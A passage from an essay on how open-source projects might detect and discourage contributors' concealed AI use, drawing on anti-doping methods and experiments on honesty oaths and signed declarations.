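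Strict liability cannot be enforced without such a trace. It would have the advantage of covering contributors who accept a code editor's suggestions without thinking of them as AI, but maintainers would still have to show that AI output was present. If they relied on a style detector, it would still make errors, and innocent contributors would lose their defence.

Bans are also weaker in open source than in sport. An athlete competes in public under a verified identity, and a ban in one sport applies in the others that follow the Code. Someone banned from an open-source project can open a new account the same day, and many projects accept contributions under pseudonyms. Ghostty's vouching and shared lists of trusted people imitate part of the licensing system. The equivalent of requiring athletes to report their whereabouts would be recording contributors' screens while they program. Few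 volunteers would tolerate that, and contributors could evade it by using AI on a second computer.

### What maintainers could borrow

Maintainers could compare a contributor's work with that person's earlier work, as the biological passport does with an athlete's blood. Someone who has written ten-word commit messages for five years and suddenly writes 70-word ones has changed something. But people may write differently because they have learnt more, changed jobs or read the project's new guidelines, and they can imitate their own old style far more easily than they can control their blood. Newcomers, whom maintainers worry about most, have no earlier work to compare. A project that checked 200 contributors every month with a 1% false positive rate would get about 24 false alarms a year. An alarm might therefore justify a friendly question at most.

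Projects already store old contributions, so maintainers can easily check them again. If a model copied a passage from another program, that passage remains in the code, and someone may later match it to the original. Retesting therefore suits a project like QEMU, whose developers worry about copying, better than one that objects to AI itself.

Informants are likely to be scarce, because a contributor who uses AI needs only a subscription, while an athlete who dopes usually needs a supplier and often a doctor or coach. Companies whose employees contribute as part of their jobs are an exception, since colleagues may know which tools they use. The reduced penalty for early admission is easier to copy. The maintainers who asked contributors privately about AI, and then let them rewrite the patch or add a tag, already offered something similar.

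Of these anti-doping methods, anonymous surveys transfer best to open-source projects, because they work even when AI use leaves no trace in the code. Suppose 400 contributors to projects with bans answer a survey that uses the same birthday method, and 30% say yes. The estimated share who broke the ban would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 40 contributors the margin would be about 21 points, so small projects would have to combine their answers.

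The athletes' surveys suggest how to design one for contributors. Sagoe and colleagues recommend neutral wording, so organisers should ask whether an AI tool wrote any part of a patch, rather than whether the person violated a policy. That would also catch people who do not regard autocompletion as AI. Organisers should use something more reliable than birthdays to decide who answers which question. Unlike sports researchers, they can also include a control question for which they already know the true share of "yes" answers, such as whether the person made more than ten commits in the past year. If the survey got that share badly wrong, they would know not to trust its figure for AI use.

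## Experiments on honesty declarations

An anonymous survey could show maintainers how many contributors break a ban, but it would not make anyone stop. A project could easily try to discourage AI use by adding a checkbox to its pull request template, requiring contributors to state that they did not use it. In the earlier model of concealment, this deters people only if it raises *c*, the personal cost of lying. Someone who would quietly ignore a rule might hesitate to make a false statement about it. Psychologists and economists have tested similar declarations, and the results seem to depend a lot on the wording.

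### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. They described two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. Governments around the world tried to apply the idea.

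In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), including all five of the original researchers, retested the finding in six experiments with 5,794 people and found no effect. They also noticed that before the insurance experiment began, one group's cars had been driven an average of about 75,000 miles and the other's about 60,000, a gap that random assignment should have prevented. In 2021, Data Colada, a blog about research methods, published evidence of fraud in the insurance data, and the journal retracted the original paper. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later raised separate concerns about the first laboratory experiment.

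The disputed claim was about *where* people sign, so the retraction is little help in deciding whether a checkbox is worth having. Kristal and colleagues warned that their results do not show whether signing works better than not signing. They do mention a tax experiment in Guatemala, where adding a signature prompt to the pop-up box in which people prove they are not robots did not increase tax collection. Contributors may pay as little attention to a box they have to tick before submitting their work.

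### Twenty-one oaths

The largest test of wording, by Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. According to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior—If the Wording Is Right*, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money in a sorting task, reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. They could lie without consequence, but the researchers knew their actual earnings and could detect every lie. Most participants first took one of 21 oaths, and a control group of 953 took none.

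The most effective of the 21 oaths reduced the share of people who under-reported their income from 31.3% to 18.5%. The average oath had a smaller effect, raising the share of income declared from 82.3% to about 86%. Ten of the oaths made a statistically significant difference.

The most effective oath, also one of the plainest, added "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" to a general promise to provide honest information. The second most effective stated that misreporting was forbidden. Young (2025) reports in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* that the 11 oaths that failed, including "I am an honest person", mostly appealed to people's character or made vague appeals to their social responsibilities.

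The 12.8-point gap between the best oath and no oath has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, if the oath groups were about equal in size. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller than 12.8 points, because the best of 21 results is usually due partly to luck.

Smaller experiments have had less success with general wording. In *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments*, Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2024) had people draw a random number on a computer and paid them €5 if they reported a five. Among the 691 who had drawn another number, 32.5% of those who signed nothing cheated, compared with 31.1% of those who signed "I hereby acknowledge the principles of ethically sound behavior" and 31.3% of those who promised to follow the rules in the instructions and read that violations could lead to exclusion from future experiments. Neither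 text mentioned reporting the number, and people signed before a 15-minute survey on inheritance tax. But with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real reduction of up to about 10 percentage points.

### Lies that nobody can see

In other experiments, as in the anonymous surveys of athletes, researchers cannot tell who lied. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the result and earns more for a higher number. Honest reports average 3.5, so a clearly higher average means that some people lied.

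*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) reports seven studies in which 7,566 people did private tasks of this kind. In one set of die rolls, reports averaged 3.85 without an oath and 3.70 with one, compared with the 3.5 expected from honest reports. Across all seven studies, an oath lowered the odds of a higher-paying report by about a fifth, though the effect was reversed in one study. Most participants had promised only that the information they gave in the study was true, so a general oath can sometimes help. However, the researchers found "mixed to no support" for oaths in earlier work outside the laboratory.

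### Declarations before exams

The most discouraging result comes from an experiment in real exams with 766 first-year business students at a German university, described in *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2019). Some students had to sign a declaration on the cover sheet that they would not use unauthorised materials or give or receive help. Supervision was light, with one supervisor for every 44 students.

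The researchers looked for copying by comparing the multiple-choice answers of students who sat next to each other with those of students who sat apart. For example, if neighbours gave the same answer to 60% of the questions and other pairs to 55%, the extra 5 percentage points would suggest copying, but would not show who had copied.

Students who signed the honesty declaration copied about twice as much as those who did not, and the increase came from weaker students. The researchers suspect that the declaration made honesty seem less normal, as if the university expected people to cheat. Everyone in a hall received the same treatment, so differences between halls, such as a lax supervisor, might explain part of the result. Supervisors also read the rules and penalties aloud in every hall, so students learned nothing new from the declaration. A checkbox declaration could help more in a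 project where many newcomers have never read the policy.

Two more recent studies of exams disagree. Alm, Button and colleagues (2026), in *Do academic honesty statements work?*, randomly gave some students an honesty statement and found no significant difference in exam results, their indicator of cheating. Exam results are an insensitive measure of cheating. If a statement stopped 5 students in 100 from cheating, and cheating would have raised each one's result by 10 marks, the average would fall by only half a mark.

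Ariail, Khayati and Hulsey (2025), in *The Effect of An Integrity Statement on Exam Cheating by Accounting Students*, analysed 8,465 online exams that software recorded through students' webcams. The software's average suspicion score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 27.23 without a statement and 24.99 with one that listed the penalties for cheating. But the researchers did not assign the statement at random, and the score is a rough guide to cheating, since one student got a high score after leaving the camera's view to deal with a noisy dog. The students knew the software was monitoring them, so a threat of punishment was more credible than it would be in a pull request template.

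Messages may reduce cheating even when people don't promise anything. *Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance* (Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,232 people taking an unsupervised online word test, some of whom were shown short motivational messages. The share who cheated on every item was 33% without a message and 19% with one. Many messages did not mention cheating, and those based on different psychological theories worked about equally well. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only specific wording helps, although the participants were reading encouragement, not taking an oath.

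### Asking people not to use AI

None of these experiments tested a signed statement about AI use. The closest evidence comes from *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). In July 2023, the researchers paid 720 online workers to summarise medical abstracts. Some workers received no instruction about AI, some were asked to write "in your own words", and some were explicitly asked not to use LLMs. The researchers also made AI harder to use for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. They used a classifier to estimate AI use in each group.

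The table compares these requests, averaged over the page layouts, with the declarations from the two experiments in which researchers could see each lie.

| Task | What people signed or read | Cheating or AI use without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting income for tax | Oath that names the income report | 31.3% | 18.5% |
| Reporting a random number | Principles of ethical behaviour | 32.5% | 31.1% |
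| Reporting a random number | Promise to follow the instructions, with a possible penalty | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Summarising an abstract | Hint to use their own words | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| Summarising an abstract | Direct request not to use LLMs | 24.4% | 18.6% |

The direct request reduced estimated AI use by about a quarter, while the hint's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Making AI harder to use had about the same effect as the direct request, and the two together worked better than either alone. Since then, tools have made it much easier to use AI without copying and pasting. In ICML's experiment with reviewers, a ban cut apparent AI use by a fifth, which suggests that a clear rule can still have roughly as large an effect as the direct request did.

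A direct request may also make people less willing to admit using AI. In a survey after the task, about 10% of workers who had received no request said they had used ChatGPT, compared with 6% of those who had received a direct one. This drop is proportionally larger than the drop in estimated use, but the numbers are small, about 25 people against 15. The workers' answers were also unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 who had left strong evidence of AI use, such as text from ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

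### Why a statement might change behaviour

A statement may simply remind people of a rule or of their own standards just when they could break it. If reminding people were its only effect, the wording would hardly matter, which is what Mukherjee and colleagues found. A specific statement also removes an excuse. Someone who has promised to be honest can tell themselves that a small omission doesn't count, but this is harder if they have promised to report their income correctly. Finally, people who break the rule and make a false statement have to lie explicitly instead of just keeping quiet. Retyping the oath instead of ticking a box made two of the 21 oaths more effective, including the best one, perhaps because people had to think about what they were stating.

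Declarations may reduce lying less when people think their lie helps everyone. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath reduced lying from 56% to 41%, but it had a much larger effect on selfish lies than on those that also benefited the other person. Contributors who believe their AI-assisted patch is good for the project may feel that a false declaration also benefits others.

*Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* studied online workers who had to flip a coin ten times and report the results. According to Ariail and colleagues' summary of the experiment, an oath reduced lying but not shirking. A box that reads "I have tested this change" might therefore not lead many more people to test their changes.

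### A signature as evidence

Even a declaration that changes nobody's behaviour can be useful later, because a contributor who signed it cannot plead ignorance of the rule if maintainers obtain proof of AI use. ICML's organisers had a stronger case for penalties because nearly all of the reviewers concerned had agreed to the ban. The signature does not raise *p*, the chance of proof, but it may justify a larger penalty *F*. Suppose a project would warn someone who overlooked the rule, a penalty equivalent to losing 20 hours, and exclude someone who lied, a penalty equivalent to losing 100 hours. With a 2% chance of proof, the expected penalty rises from 0.4 hours to 2 hours.

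The statement has to be specific for this purpose too. Someone who ticked "I followed the AI policy" can argue that they did not think it covered autocompletion. If an agent ticked the box, as some did in Yang and colleagues' test, maintainers can still hold the contributor responsible for the patch, but they cannot fairly accuse that person of lying.

### Wording a checkbox

Compare two statements that a project with a ban might put in its pull request template:

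- "I have followed this project's AI policy."
- "No AI tool, including code completion in my editor, wrote any of the code, comments or tests in this pull request."

A contributor who hasn't read the policy can tick the first and believe it is true, whereas the second states the rule. *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (2026), a review of research on students, similarly concludes that broad statements are too vague to govern uses such as editing, translation and debugging.

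Specific wording matters even more where a project allows some AI use, because people may carry a permission over to tasks it does not cover. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students wrote an essay and took a multiple-choice test that prohibited outside help. Among students not allowed to use ChatGPT for the essay, 1% admitted using forbidden help in the test, and the figure was almost 10 percentage points higher among those allowed to use it. Projects such as GCC, which accept AI-generated test cases but not substantial AI-generated code, could therefore ask contributors about each separately.

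In the earlier example, 40 of 100 AI users concealed their use under a ban. If a specific checkbox worked as well as the best oath in the tax game, about 24 would still conceal it. If it worked as well as the direct request to online workers, about 30 would. Either reduction would make the extra line of text worthwhile for maintainers who want to save reviewers' time, but not for those worried about copyright.

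None of the experiments involved open-source contributors, and declarations may reduce dishonesty less among them than in these studies. In the tax game, people could save no more than about 31 cents on average by lying, whereas a contributor might save hours of work. Participants also chose only once or a few times, while a regular contributor might tick the same box every week until they stop reading it. Ariail and colleagues ask whether statements lose their effect with wide use, but cannot tell from their data.

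The best time to ask is also less clear for code. In the tax game, oaths worked slightly better just before people reported their income, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025). Participants who were honest at that point only had to pay the tax. Contributors opening a pull request have already written the code, and those who used AI would have to discard it to be honest. A project with a ban could show newcomers the rule before they start and add a second box for people who used AI and are willing to rewrite the change.

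Projects with a disclosure rule could test the wording themselves, because they can see how many people disclose. They could show each new contributor one of two versions at random and compare disclosure rates. If one version led to disclosure in 5% of pull requests and the other in 10%, about 430 pull requests per version, each from a different person, would usually be enough to detect the difference.
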